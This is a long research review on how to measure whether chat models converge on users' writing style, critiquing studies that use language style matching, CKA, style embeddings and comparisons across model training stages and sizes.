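They divided each conversation into eight phases. A conversation counted as converging if the gap in complexity between user and model was smaller in the last phase than in the first and had narrowed at least twice along the way. They then shuffled the turns at least 1,000 times, keeping each turn with its speaker, and repeated the count. These are the shares of conversations that met the criterion:

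| Measure | English, real order | English, shuffled | German, real order | German, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 35.7% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Dependency length | 41.5% | 47.2% | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| Combined score | 41.2% | 47.3% | 43.2% | 48.2% |
| Share of long links | 45.1% | 46.0% | 46.6% | 47.2% |

The gap never shrank more often than chance would predict, although 41 per cent might look like substantial convergence without the shuffled figures for comparison. On the first three measures in English, it shrank reliably less often than chance. This may be because users' later messages tend to be short follow-ups, such as "make it funnier", while the replies stay elaborate.

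Wang, Chen and colleagues report convergence in four of five collections of human conversations, but only two of the four results are convincing. When people explained a board game in German, the gap in the combined score shrank in 76 per cent of conversations, compared with 48 per cent after shuffling. In 33 Japanese conversations, the gap in dependency length shrank in 76 per cent, compared with 49 per cent after shuffling. The other two results each depend on one measure out of four. In one of these collections, 1,855 video chats between strangers, the gap in the combined score shrank less often than after shuffling, in 39 per cent of chats compared with 48 per cent. Chatbot conversations therefore look much like small talk between people, and the difference between them and the board-game explanations may come from the task.

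The test detects only growing similarity, so it would miss a model that matched the user's complexity from its first reply. The researchers also pooled models of all sizes, so their results can't show whether larger models converge more than smaller ones.

### A trend across several measures

One statistic did show a trend. Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) is a method for comparing the layers of neural networks, and Wang, Chen and colleagues used it to compare the speakers within each phase. They built a table X for the user, with a row for each turn and a column for each of the four complexity measures, and a table Y for the model. The distance between the two speakers is then

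distance = 1 − ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀY compares each of the user's four columns with each of the model's four columns across the turns of the phase. The double bars stand for the overall size of the resulting table. The distance is 0 when the two patterns match perfectly and close to 1 when they are unrelated. It fell by 0.0156 per phase in English and 0.0174 in German, a total of about 0.11 and 0.12 between the first phase and the last.

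This is hard to interpret as the model copying the user's style or the user copying the model's. The formula compares every column with every other, so a match between the user's tree depth and the model's dependency length counts as similarity. The researchers also rescaled the measures before comparing them, which removes much of the information about how complex each speaker's sentences are. Their example of a small distance is a speaker who answers simpler constructions with longer dependencies, which would look like divergence on any single measure.

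The distance is always 0 for a phase with only one turn per speaker, because the fraction in the formula always equals 1 for tables with one row. Of the 7,850 English conversations, 6,537 had at least one such phase, because they had fewer than 16 turns per speaker to divide among eight phases. If a conversation had 12 turns per speaker, with two in each of the first four phases and one in each of the last four, the distance would drop to 0 halfway through, whatever the speakers wrote.

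Single-turn phases can't be the whole explanation, because the slope was still −0.0150 in the 1,313 conversations with at least 16 turns per speaker. But phases with two or three turns are also unreliable. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard version of CKA can give misleading results when tables have more columns than rows. With the four complexity measures as columns and turns as rows, this applies to every phase of fewer than four turns.

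Only 184 English conversations had the 32 turns per speaker needed to put four in every phase. Their slope was −0.0101, about a third shallower than the original but still statistically significant. In German, the trend was no longer significant without the shorter conversations, but very few conversations remained. Wang, Chen and colleagues report no shuffled comparison for linear CKA. That would be the obvious next test, since shuffling greatly changed the interpretation of the single measures.

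### Burrows's Delta and style embeddings

Researchers who try to identify the author of an anonymous text also need to measure how alike two texts are in style. One of their best-known tools is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) applies it to books of the New Testament. The researcher chooses the most frequent words in a collection, leaving out characters' names, and calculates how far each text's use of each word lies from the collection's average, in standard deviations. Delta is the average difference between the two texts:

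Delta = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₘ(A) − zₘ(B)|) / m

Here *m* is the number of words and *z* is a text's distance from the average for one word. An invented example with two words:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | User | Model | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5% | 1 point | 4% | 6% | 2 |
| but | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1 |

Delta is 1.5, and a lower value would mean that the texts were more alike. The difference for "the" is twenty times the difference for "but" in percentage points, yet it counts only twice as much. In practice, researchers compare the frequencies of many more words. They also need long texts, because in a 20-word message "but" makes up either none of the words or at least 5 per cent, and 5 per cent is 45 standard deviations above the average in this example.

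A style embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network on texts by known authors so that two texts by the same person get similar lists. They then compare the lists using cosine similarity or a related measure. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, and the network can pick up punctuation and phrasing as well as word choice, but it can also pick up topic. If one Reddit user always writes about cars and another about knitting, the network can tell them apart by topic alone.

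Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to prevent this. They trained networks on sets of three Reddit comments, two by one author and the third by someone else. In one version, the third comment came from the same conversation as the first, so topic was of little help. The networks then had to choose which of two comments was by the author of a given comment, where guessing would be right half the time:

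| Source of the other author's comment in training | Correct when the other author's comment is random | Correct when it is from the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the sample | 77% | 59% |
| The same conversation | 70% | 68% |

The network trained without the control lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing when topic no longer helped. A chatbot's reply nearly always shares the user's topic, so such a network could rate the reply and the user's message as similar in style when they are mostly similar in content.

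Older measures have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, cites a study of two Greek newspaper authors in which topic significantly affected four of ten frequent function words. In another experiment, the accuracy of a program that recognised authors by three-character sequences fell from 100 to 44.6 per cent when it was tested on texts from a different domain than its training texts.

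*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) found that embeddings trained to recognise authors capture some aspects of style. For measures based on word or character counts, researchers can reduce the effect of topic by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, so that "I washed the jumper" becomes "I VERB the NOUN". Embeddings usually need the original words, so for them it is better to compare texts on the same topic.

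### Imitating a person on request

Most recent studies of whole-style similarity ask a model to imitate somebody. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for that text in the writer's style. Programs trained to recognise shared authorship then compared the result with the original. For GPT-4o, they judged the following shares to be by the same author:

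| Kind of text | With five samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 93% |
| Emails | 96% | 85% |
| Forum posts | 64% | 57% |
| Blog posts | 19% | 8% |

GPT-4o's score for imitating journalists is almost perfect in the first column, but it scored nearly as well without seeing any of their writing, so most of the score must come from the subject matter and the conventions of news. The difference between the columns is a better measure of imitation, and it ranges from 2 to 11 percentage points. Giving models ten samples instead of two had little effect.

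Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite a stranger's text in the target writer's style, so the content came from the stranger, not the target. Six authorship verification methods mostly judged that the target had not written the resulting emails, text messages and tweets, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence instruction. The change of content probably explains much of the contrast with the email results in *Catch Me If You Can?*, although the methods also differ. Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than texts by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest this is because GPT-4o varied its vocabulary too much, whereas people repeat their favourite phrases.

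Newer models are not necessarily much better. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026. Each model read three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. On a style embedding called LUAR, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came closest to its targets, at 0.300. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.377, and the other four models scored about 0.45 to 0.49. Most imitations were therefore less like the target than another customer's review would be.

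Copying also explains much of Gemini's result. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences identical to ones in the samples with each of two prompts, even though one prompt explicitly forbade copying. The comparable figure for different reviews by the same person was 58. In other places Gemini changed only a few words, turning "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The embedding counted all of this as similar style, so anyone using an embedding to measure accommodation should also check for reused phrases.

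Gupta and Ishihara did not collect reviews that the models wrote without any samples, so their distances don't show how far each model moved toward its target. A model that ended up 0.45 from its target might have started at 0.60 and adapted considerably, or it might have started at 0.45 and not adapted at all.

### Drifting without a request

A model's ability to imitate a style when asked is weak evidence of how it writes in an ordinary chat. OLMo-2-7B, for instance, used far more African American English when asked to than by default. The GPT-4o personas are better evidence of unprompted change, since nobody told them to adopt each other's grammar.

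Without such an instruction, a model can also move away from the user's style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examines how three models rewrite people's personal stories. The rewrites all shifted toward a similar style and varied less than the originals, even though the models had each writer's full text. But a request to rewrite invites changes, so chat replies may not show the same pattern.

To measure unprompted drift in chats, researchers could calculate the within-versus-between gap among users who asked about the same topic. They would also need to know what counts as a close match, because even one person's messages differ from each other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the difference between model and human text by how much two consecutive human passages typically differ. In a chat, the equivalent would be the typical distance between two messages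 by the same user. A reply closer to the user's message than that would probably contain some of the user's sentences.

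## Checking that a score reflects copied tone

Before trusting a measure of style, researchers can try it on texts whose style they already know. The score should rise when someone writes replies that deliberately copy a user's tone, and stay the same when only the topic or length changes. It should also roughly match readers' judgments and other measures of the same thing. Few studies of chat models have run these checks, but there is some evidence on each.

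### Planting a known style

Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, tested 18 ways of comparing the style of two sentences. They used pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different styles, such as "Are you one of their fans?" and "r u a fan of them or something?" Each measure also got a second pair on another subject and had to match the informal sentence with the informal one. Five people tried each item on formality or complexity, and the researchers dropped those that most of the five got wrong. These are the shares that some of the measures got right, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

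| Measure | Formal or informal | Simple or complex | With or without contractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a language model from Google | 82% | 68% | 100% |
| Punctuation | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| Share of function words | 48% | 52% | 100% |
| Which function-word categories occur | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Neither function-word measure could distinguish formal from informal writing. The overall share of function words did detect every contraction, because writing "it's" for "it is" changes the word count. The test is hard on function-word measures because a single sentence contains so few function words. The measure in the last row found no difference between the two possible answers in 62 per cent of all items, so its choice in those items was random. LSM might do better on several hundred words, but there seems to be no comparable test at that length.

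Another approach is to add the style in increasing amounts and check whether the score rises. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model that plays the part of a user toward writing more like real users, at four strengths. People and a language model then rated the messages from 1 to 5. The average human rating rose at every step, from 2.23 to 3.77, and the model's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. But on one of the three aspects of style, the model's rating rose only from 1.02 to 1.50, while the human rating rose from 2.18 to 3.32. A model can therefore judge style well overall and still miss part of it. The ratings also measured likeness to users in general, so a measure of accommodation would need the same test with individual users' styles.

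Style embeddings do register some deliberately introduced differences. *Mind the Style* (2026) had people talk to either a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot. The two versions' sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.42, while the similarity between the two groups of users was 0.99. This is good evidence that the users didn't adapt much. The paper instead cites the low similarity between users and their own chatbot, −0.25 for the friendly version and −0.36 for the direct one. Those figures are weaker evidence, because two very different writers can move toward each other and still be far apart.

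### Changing only the topic or the length

Wegmann and Nguyen's test keeps the content the same, so it can't show how a measure scores sentences when style and content conflict. Wegmann and colleagues later devised a harder version, in which the measure compares a sentence with two others, one in the same style on a different subject and one with the same meaning in a different style. A measure of style should score the same-style sentence as closer.

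Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, ran this version on several embeddings, including their own. They had trained theirs partly on pairs of near-identical sentences that GPT-4 wrote to differ in one of 40 features, such as sarcasm, politeness or emoji. The embeddings chose the sentence in the same style this often:

| Embedding | Formality | Emoji | Average of five features |
|---|---|---|---|
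| LUAR | 14% | 2% | 3% |
| Wegmann and colleagues' | 70% | 7% | 22% |
| StyleDistance | 72% | 15% | 29% |

All three averages are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the embeddings mostly followed the content. LUAR, which Gupta and Ishihara used to judge imitated reviews, followed it almost every time. The test is more extreme than a conversation, because a reply shares the user's topic but doesn't paraphrase the user's message. But the results are a strong reason to compare only replies to the same request, and to be especially careful with emoji.

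Length needs a similar check, since long turns tend to get long replies, and that alone can raise a coordination score. One check is to shorten a reply without changing its style and see whether the score changes.

### Asking readers

No published study seems to have correlated LSM or style embeddings with readers' judgements of how far a chatbot's reply copies a user's tone. The closest evidence is *The Adaptation Paradox*, an experiment in which 162 Americans each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half the participants, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, a program counted function words in the user's last five messages and turned the counts into an instruction, such as to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone.

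Afterwards, the participants rated whether the chatbot's style "seemed to adapt to the way I was talking". The fixed chatbot averaged 4.14 out of 5 and the adaptive one 3.74. Users of the fixed chatbot were also more satisfied. The researchers call this a paradox because they regard the adaptive chatbot as objectively better at matching. They suggest that the adaptive chatbot's changes of style made it seem incoherent.

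The objective advantage was small, though. Average LSM did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. Only the trend differed, with LSM falling over the conversation with the fixed chatbot but holding up better with the adaptive one, by about 0.006 per turn. The instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone in ways that LSM doesn't count, or they may have produced very little copying. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't prove that readers dislike real copying. It does show that users may not notice any adaptation even when a chatbot is instructed to adapt.

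The ratings are also limited because each participant saw only one chatbot and couldn't know how it would have answered somebody else. A chatbot that is friendly to everyone can easily feel attentive. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), readers rated replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Replies by three language models tended to follow a template, yet they averaged 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology.

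Readers may also miss real matching because people pay little attention to function words, as Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues (2011) say in their dating study, *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability*. But a measure that readers can't confirm is a poor measure of tone, even if it captures grammar well. According to *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon*, some of the research linking convergence with liking concerns convergence that people *perceived*.

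A correlation between a style-matching score and some other outcome can't replace readers' judgements, because it may have another cause. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a small trial with Afghan women, higher LSM between participant and chatbot was associated with larger falls in anxiety and depression scores. The women were not native speakers of English, and the researchers think this may have influenced their use of function words. More fluent participants might both match the chatbot better and benefit more from the conversation.

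A better test would show readers a user's message and two replies with the same content, one in the user's tone and one in an ordinary tone, and ask which sounds more like the user. Researchers could then check how often the reply that readers choose also gets the higher score.

### When measures disagree

Blevins and colleagues applied four measures to the same replies from sixteen models in three collections of dialogues. Across the 48 pairings of model and collection, the models significantly outscored the human replies in 79 per cent for reusing the previous turn's words, 63 per cent for matching its length and 35 per cent for repeating names. The ranking of the models also depended on the measure, since base models generally converged more than instruction-tuned ones but repeated fewer names.

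Even two measures of grammatical similarity can give different results. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models shared more grammatical structure with the preceding turn than people did, but did not show more conditional reuse, which is reuse that depends on what the preceding turn contained. A model that always writes in common constructions could produce this pattern without adapting to anyone.

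Two measures can disagree without either being faulty, because a model, like a person, can adapt on one feature and not on another. It might copy names and ignore length, for example. Disagreement is a bigger problem when the two measures are supposed to capture the same thing, or when a paper reports one of them as "convergence" in general.

### Does liking come from convergence or earlier similarity?

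Researchers often justify using LSM by pointing to its link with how much people like each other. If people like those who already write as they do, that link is not evidence that LSM detects adaptation.

The results of the dissertation *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* favour convergence, but they don't rule out earlier similarity, which also predicted men's interest in the women they met face to face. Online chats are a closer comparison for chatbots, but the evidence from them is weaker, because matching predicted only the men's interest. A typical style might also be likeable in itself, because people may find it easier to process.

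The dating study prompted the same dispute on Language Log. One commenter argued that if a match is already visible in a speed date, the couple probably talked alike before they met. The blog's author replied that accommodation and priming both work quickly. Settling this requires a sample of each person's writing from before they met. Even then, two people who start out alike can't converge much, so a measure of change can make them look unresponsive.

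*Language-Style Similarity and Social Networks* analysed essays by 285 students and 1.7 million Yelp reviews, each collected in two waves. People with similar styles were more likely to become friends, and friends' styles then grew more alike. The essays and reviews weren't replies to friends, so turn-by-turn copying can't explain the result. But friends also share experiences, which could change their writing in the same direction.

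James Pennebaker, one of the psychologists who developed LSM, came to think that it reflects engagement rather than liking, according to Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*. He and a colleague found about as much matching in hostile conversations on President Nixon's Watergate tapes as in friendly ones. *Latent Semantic Similarity and Language Style Matching in Initial Dyadic Interactions* found no association between LSM and involvement in conversations between people who had just met, which casts doubt on the engagement explanation too. The researchers suggest that LSM arises when people feeling strong emotion repeat each other's words. Under either explanation, high LSM would not show that a chatbot had copied a user's friendliness.

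### Trading synchrony against a stable persona

A chatbot that copies every change in its user's style will have no consistent style of its own. In *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) tried to measure this trade-off using conversations from the companion-chatbot experiment. Brandt described each message with eight numbers: informality, sentiment, sentence length, readability, the share of function words, and the rates of social, emotional and thinking-related words. Each number is a distance from the chatbot's usual style, in standard deviations. Synchrony is the cosine similarity between the chatbot's numbers and the user's, and stability is the similarity between one chatbot turn and the next.

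Brandt then simulated several policies for how the chatbot should adapt. These are four of them:

| Policy | What the chatbot does | Synchrony | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Keeps its usual style | 0.079 | 1.000 |
| Uncapped | Adopts the style of the user's latest message | 1.000 | 0.542 |
| Dead-band | Does the same, but ignores very small differences | 0.997 | 0.545 |
| Hybrid | Moves part of the way, by at most 0.25 per turn | 0.829 | 0.878 |

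The hybrid policy seems to gain a lot of stability for a small loss of synchrony. It also reduced the share of turns in which the chatbot changed register (formal, neutral or informal) from 25 to 9 per cent. In Brandt's example, a user who has been writing formally suddenly asks "u good?" The uncapped chatbot answers "yo im good! just chillin", while the hybrid one begins "Haha, of course. I'm doing well". The policies ranked in the same order for synchrony on three public collections of dialogues, but the hybrid policy often lost much more synchrony there.

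However, the scores in the table were calculated from the style each policy aimed for, without any model-written replies. The uncapped policy scores 1.000 because its target is the user's style. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote replies for 25 conversations, switching from the uncapped to the hybrid policy raised stability by 0.131 and 0.163, less than half the simulated gain of 0.336. Synchrony fell by 0.083 for both models.

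Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how far the chatbot moves. Suppose a user is 2 standard deviations more informal than the chatbot's usual style and writes sentences 1 standard deviation shorter. A reply that shifts by only 0.2 and 0.1 in the same directions has a synchrony of 1, although it covers a tenth of the distance. In the simulation, the chatbot starts from its usual style, so even a small first step toward the user scores 1. This probably makes the hybrid policy look more responsive than a user would find it. The static policy's score of 0.079 is also hard to interpret, because the usual style should be zero on all eight features and cosine similarity is undefined for a list of zeros.

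Brandt compared synchrony with LSM across 2,470 turns and found a correlation of 0.062. This is so close to zero that the two have almost nothing in common, though Brandt treats it as support for synchrony because it is statistically significant. In another check, Brandt scored the messages with a style embedding, then removed everything except the function words and scored them again. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.069. This is weak support for Brandt's conclusion that the embedding captures style rather than topic, although removing most of the words also leaves very unnatural text.

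Nobody rated the hybrid policy's replies, so it is unknown whether users would find them more coherent or notice that the chatbot was adapting.

### Replies that fool the measures

Invented examples can show which errors to look for. Suppose a user writes, "I worked really hard on this and I am proud of it," and a chatbot answers, "You worked really hard on this and you are proud of it. Wow." Most readers would take the reply as mockery. But the two messages have nearly the same function words, so their language style matching (LSM) score is about 0.97. They also share most of their grammar, and a sentiment scorer that looks for words such as "proud" would rate both as positive.

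A warm reply to a curt user causes a different error. If someone writes, "It was due on Monday," the chatbot might answer, "I'm so sorry about that! It is on a van now and should be with you by noon." Both messages contain an impersonal pronoun, an auxiliary verb and a preposition. Each of these counts as a match in the first half of the coordination score, even though the reply doesn't copy the user's tone. Subtracting the model's usual rates removes most of this error.

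A chatbot can also copy only the greeting. If a user opens with "yo, quick question" and the reply begins "Yo!" followed by 200 words of ordinary prose, a test for slang will count the reply as casual. The LSM score will barely change because of one word in 200. Neither result describes the reply well, so it is better to score the opening and the rest separately.

### What function words can detect

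Function words work best when copying a tone also changes the grammar. In the wool-jumper example, they make up more than half of the casual reply but only about a third of the formal one, mainly because the casual reply uses words like "it", "just" and "some". The detection is much less reliable for other kinds of copying:

| What the model copies | Do function words show it? |
|---|---|
| Note form, without articles or pronouns | Yes, in long enough texts |
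| Contractions | Yes, in the overall share of function words |
| "We" instead of "you" | Only if each pronoun has its own count |
| "You and I" instead of "you and me" | No, because both pronouns are in the same category |
| Slang, emoji or lower case | No, unless the grammar changes too |
| Friendliness, hostility or sarcasm | Not reliably |

Researchers need human readers to rate friendliness and sarcasm, or a language model whose ratings they have compared with human ratings on the same kind of reply.

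## What comparisons across model size and training have found

Many chat models come in families, with several sizes and both a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. Researchers can give the whole family the same dialogues and see which versions converge more on the user's style. Size means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so a 1B model has about a billion parameters.

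Blevins and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind, a turn-replacement study of sixteen models. They tested Llama 3 at 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B and Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Each model wrote 1,918 replies in everyday dialogues from DailyDialog, 2,280 in film dialogues and 6,568 in radio interviews, with a limit of 40 tokens per reply.

They compared each reply with the turn before it on four measures. One was matching length, and another was LSM, averaged over its nine classes of function words. The third was repeating names, and the fourth was "token novelty", the share of a reply's words that the previous turn did not contain. The formula they give for novelty actually calculates the share of *repeated* words. But random turns score higher than real replies, 0.79 against 0.76 in DailyDialog, which makes sense only if the scores count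 new words. The following table subtracts them from 1 to show the share of repeated words, and averages the eight base models and the eight tuned ones:

| Measure | Dialogues | Random turns | Humans | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | Everyday | 0.505 | 0.538 | 0.574 | 0.533 |
| | Films | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.522 |
| | Interviews | 0.480 | 0.530 | 0.525 | 0.527 |
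| Repeated words | Everyday | 0.211 | 0.243 | 0.327 | 0.267 |
| | Films | 0.210 | 0.244 | 0.344 | 0.298 |
| | Interviews | 0.411 | 0.414 | 0.504 | 0.370 |
| Repeated names | Everyday | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| | Films | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.075 |
| | Interviews | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.121 | 0.203 |

The table leaves out length because the published length scores for films and interviews are identical, so at least one set must be wrong. The 70B Llama model also has the same length score before and after tuning in all three collections.

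These errors may affect one of the main results, that models significantly outscored humans on length in 30 of 48 cases. Up to 16 of those come from the interviews, where every model's published score is far above the human one. The count of 30 may still be right if Blevins and colleagues calculated it from correct data and made the errors only when filling in the table.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

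In DailyDialog, the human replies scored 0.538 for function words, the base models between 0.566 and 0.579, and the tuned models between 0.493 and 0.570. Every base model scored higher than its tuned version in both DailyDialog and the film dialogues. In the interviews, seven of the eight tuned models scored higher than their base versions, but by at most 0.008. Base models repeated more of the previous turn's words than their tuned versions did in all eight pairs and all three collections.

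The order is reversed for repeated names. In DailyDialog, humans scored 0.015, base models 0.014 to 0.022 and tuned models 0.037 to 0.067. In 1,918 replies, that is about 28 repeated names for humans and between 71 and 129 for tuned models. Part of the reason may be that assistants tend to acknowledge people politely. If a caller says "This is Mr Lee", a tuned model may well begin with "Thank you, Mr Lee", where a person would just ask what the call is about.

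In the interviews too, tuned models repeated more names than their base versions, but only two of them scored slightly higher than the humans. People on the radio often name the person or place they are discussing. The 40-token limit left the models less room to do so.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models repeat more words because their training rewards fitting the text they are given, while instruction tuning encourages models to contribute something new. This explanation is plausible for words in general but less convincing for function words, because a model can add new information without changing how often it writes "the" or "and".

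They also suggest that tuned models are often closer to human behaviour, since base models score higher than humans. The average function-word scores in DailyDialog support this, at 0.533 for tuned models and 0.538 for humans, but individual models differ widely. The largest tuned Gemma model scored 0.493 in DailyDialog and 0.465 in the films, both lower than the scores for random human turns in either dataset. Either this model moved away from its partners' style, or its own writing habits lowered its score.

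### How often the models use conjunctions

The tuned model's use of conjunctions appears to be habitual. In an example from Blevins and colleagues, a shop assistant says, "Yes, our over-the-counter medicine is over there on that shelf." The largest base Gemma model replied, "Thank you." The tuned version replied, "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The shop assistant's line has no conjunctions, and neither does the base model's reply, so the base model scores 1 for conjunctions. The tuned model scores 0 because of its single "And".

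The tuned model used more conjunctions than the human in 47.0 per cent of turns, and more than its base version in 59.1 per cent. Only 39 per cent of the human replies contain a conjunction.

A short calculation shows that such habits could explain the scores without any adaptation. Suppose that 39 per cent of the partner's turns contain a conjunction, and that a reply contains one at a fixed rate whatever the partner wrote. If the score averages 0.8 when both turns have a conjunction, then

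expected score = 0.61 × (1 − rate) + 0.8 × 0.39 × rate

| Writer | Rate | Expected score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Gemma, base | 20% (assumed) | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Human | 39% (reported) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Largest Gemma, tuned | 70% (assumed) | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The two assumed rates are guesses that fit the published scores, so the close match in the last two columns is only weak evidence for them. But they also imply that in 56 per cent of turns (0.70 × 0.80) the tuned model would use a conjunction and its base version would not, and that in 43 per cent the tuned model would use one and the human would not. The reported figures are close, at 59.1 and 47.0 per cent, though they also include turns where both writers used conjunctions and the tuned model used more.

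The base models' high scores probably have a similar cause. All eight outscored the humans in DailyDialog on conjunctions, quantifiers, adverbs and impersonal pronouns. The largest Llama base model used quantifiers, at least, less often than people did. The difference between base and tuned models' scores on function words may therefore largely reflect how often their replies use these words.

### Grammar in the same replies

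*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* tests this idea on the sixteen models' DailyDialog replies. It measures what share of the grammatical rules in the human turn reappear in the model's reply. On average, base models reused about 16 per cent of the rules and tuned models about 22 per cent. The tuned version reused more in all eight pairs, the opposite of the result for function words.

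The tuned models also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations, which means much of this overlap does not come from copying the partner. Having the real previous turn instead of an unrelated one multiplied the odds of reuse by about 3.2 for base models but only 2.4 for tuned ones.

For base models, a reply with 2.7 times as many different grammar rules had about seven times the odds of containing any given rule from the previous turn. After adjustment for the number of rules in a reply, tuned models had 40 per cent *lower* odds of reuse than base models. With the same adjustment, base models had 2.0 to 2.5 times the odds of humans. Five tuned models also had higher odds than humans, but by a smaller margin, and the three larger tuned Gemma models were no different from humans.

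This adjustment doesn't isolate a model's underlying tendency to copy, since the amount of grammar in a reply is part of how the model writes. It also relies on comparable replies, which can be scarce. Only a third of the largest tuned Gemma model's replies fell within the central range of sizes it shared with its base version. A second analysis, limited to replies in each pair's shared range, still found 35 per cent lower odds for tuned models. Topic could still explain some of the reuse.

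The paper also found that in all eight pairs, the tuned model's replies were closer in meaning to the previous turn than the base model's were. On a measure of word similarity that gives rare words more weight, the tuned model was closer in four pairs and the base model in the other four. Since base models always repeated more words overall, their extra repetition seems to come largely from common words, which are likely to recur by chance.

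### One training stage at a time

Instruction tuning usually has several stages. The model first learns from sample replies and then goes through preference training. Some developers add a third stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. A comparison of the first and last versions can't show which stage changed the model. Kou and colleagues followed ten open models through their tuning stages.

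For British spelling, the OLMo-2 models had these convergence ratios, where 0.1 means that the replies shifted a tenth as far as the requests:

| Size | Base | After sample replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| 7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| 32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

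The first two training stages each reduced convergence at every model size, and the last stage changed little. Preference training lowered convergence to British spelling in nine of the ten models and to informal English in all ten. These results are better evidence about training than the function-word scores, because a fixed habit doesn't raise the ratio. Kou and colleagues also compared the base and final versions of 12 other models. Convergence to informal English was lower in the final version of all 12, and convergence to British spelling was lower in nine.

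However, results for base models depend heavily on the prompt. When Kou and colleagues put informal requests into the format used for the tuned versions, the base version of OLMo-2-7B had a ratio of 0.413, possibly because it was continuing in the user's voice. In their main results, its ratio is 0.023, lower than the 0.039 after the first stage of training, which uses sample replies. Researchers who use only one prompt format, as Blevins and colleagues did, could therefore find either a large fall or a small rise after that stage, depending on the format.

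Preference training usually reduces convergence, but it doesn't have to. Kou and colleagues repeated preference training for OLMo-2-1B with extra pairs in which the better reply matched the user's African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the training data, the ratio rose by 0.043 on dialect features absent from the pairs.

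The model partly learned to write dialect to everyone. Its replies to users of standard English gained an average of 0.56 dialect features per 100 words. Kou and colleagues then made a better set of pairs, some of which penalised exaggerated dialect or dialect in replies to standard English. The new set raised the ratio by 0.173, with no detectable increase in dialect for users of standard English.

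The model trained with the improved method still used some dialect when a user explicitly asked for standard English, and the same method raised the ratio by only 0.017 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. But the experiment shows that convergence after instruction tuning depends at least partly on which replies the developers reward, so low convergence is not inevitable.

Existing preference training may also favour some users over others, even when the finished model writes standard English to all of them. To test this, Kou and colleagues prepared two replies with the same content, one matching the user's variety of English and one in standard English. They measured how much each training stage changed the probability of each reply. After they adjusted for how likely the replies had been beforehand, they found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African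 American English and Singlish in all ten models.

That result is uncertain because Kou and colleagues chose this analysis after registering their plans, and their registered analysis found a clear effect in only two of the ten models. The comparison is also mainly of spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so the training may affect these kinds of features differently, regardless of the status of the people who use them.

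### Do larger models converge less?

Blevins and colleagues state in their abstract that larger models converge less than smaller ones, but in the text they describe the trend as slight and not statistically significant. They tested it with 24 correlations between model size and score, one for each combination of measure, collection and type of training. All 24 are negative, but the lowest p value is 0.146, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

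Each correlation appears to use eight models, the four Llama and four Gemma sizes. The published p values are consistent with eight models, apart from one that is probably a misprint. With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be significant, and the strongest in the table is −0.563. A test this small would miss most moderate effects, so the lack of significance doesn't show that size makes no difference.

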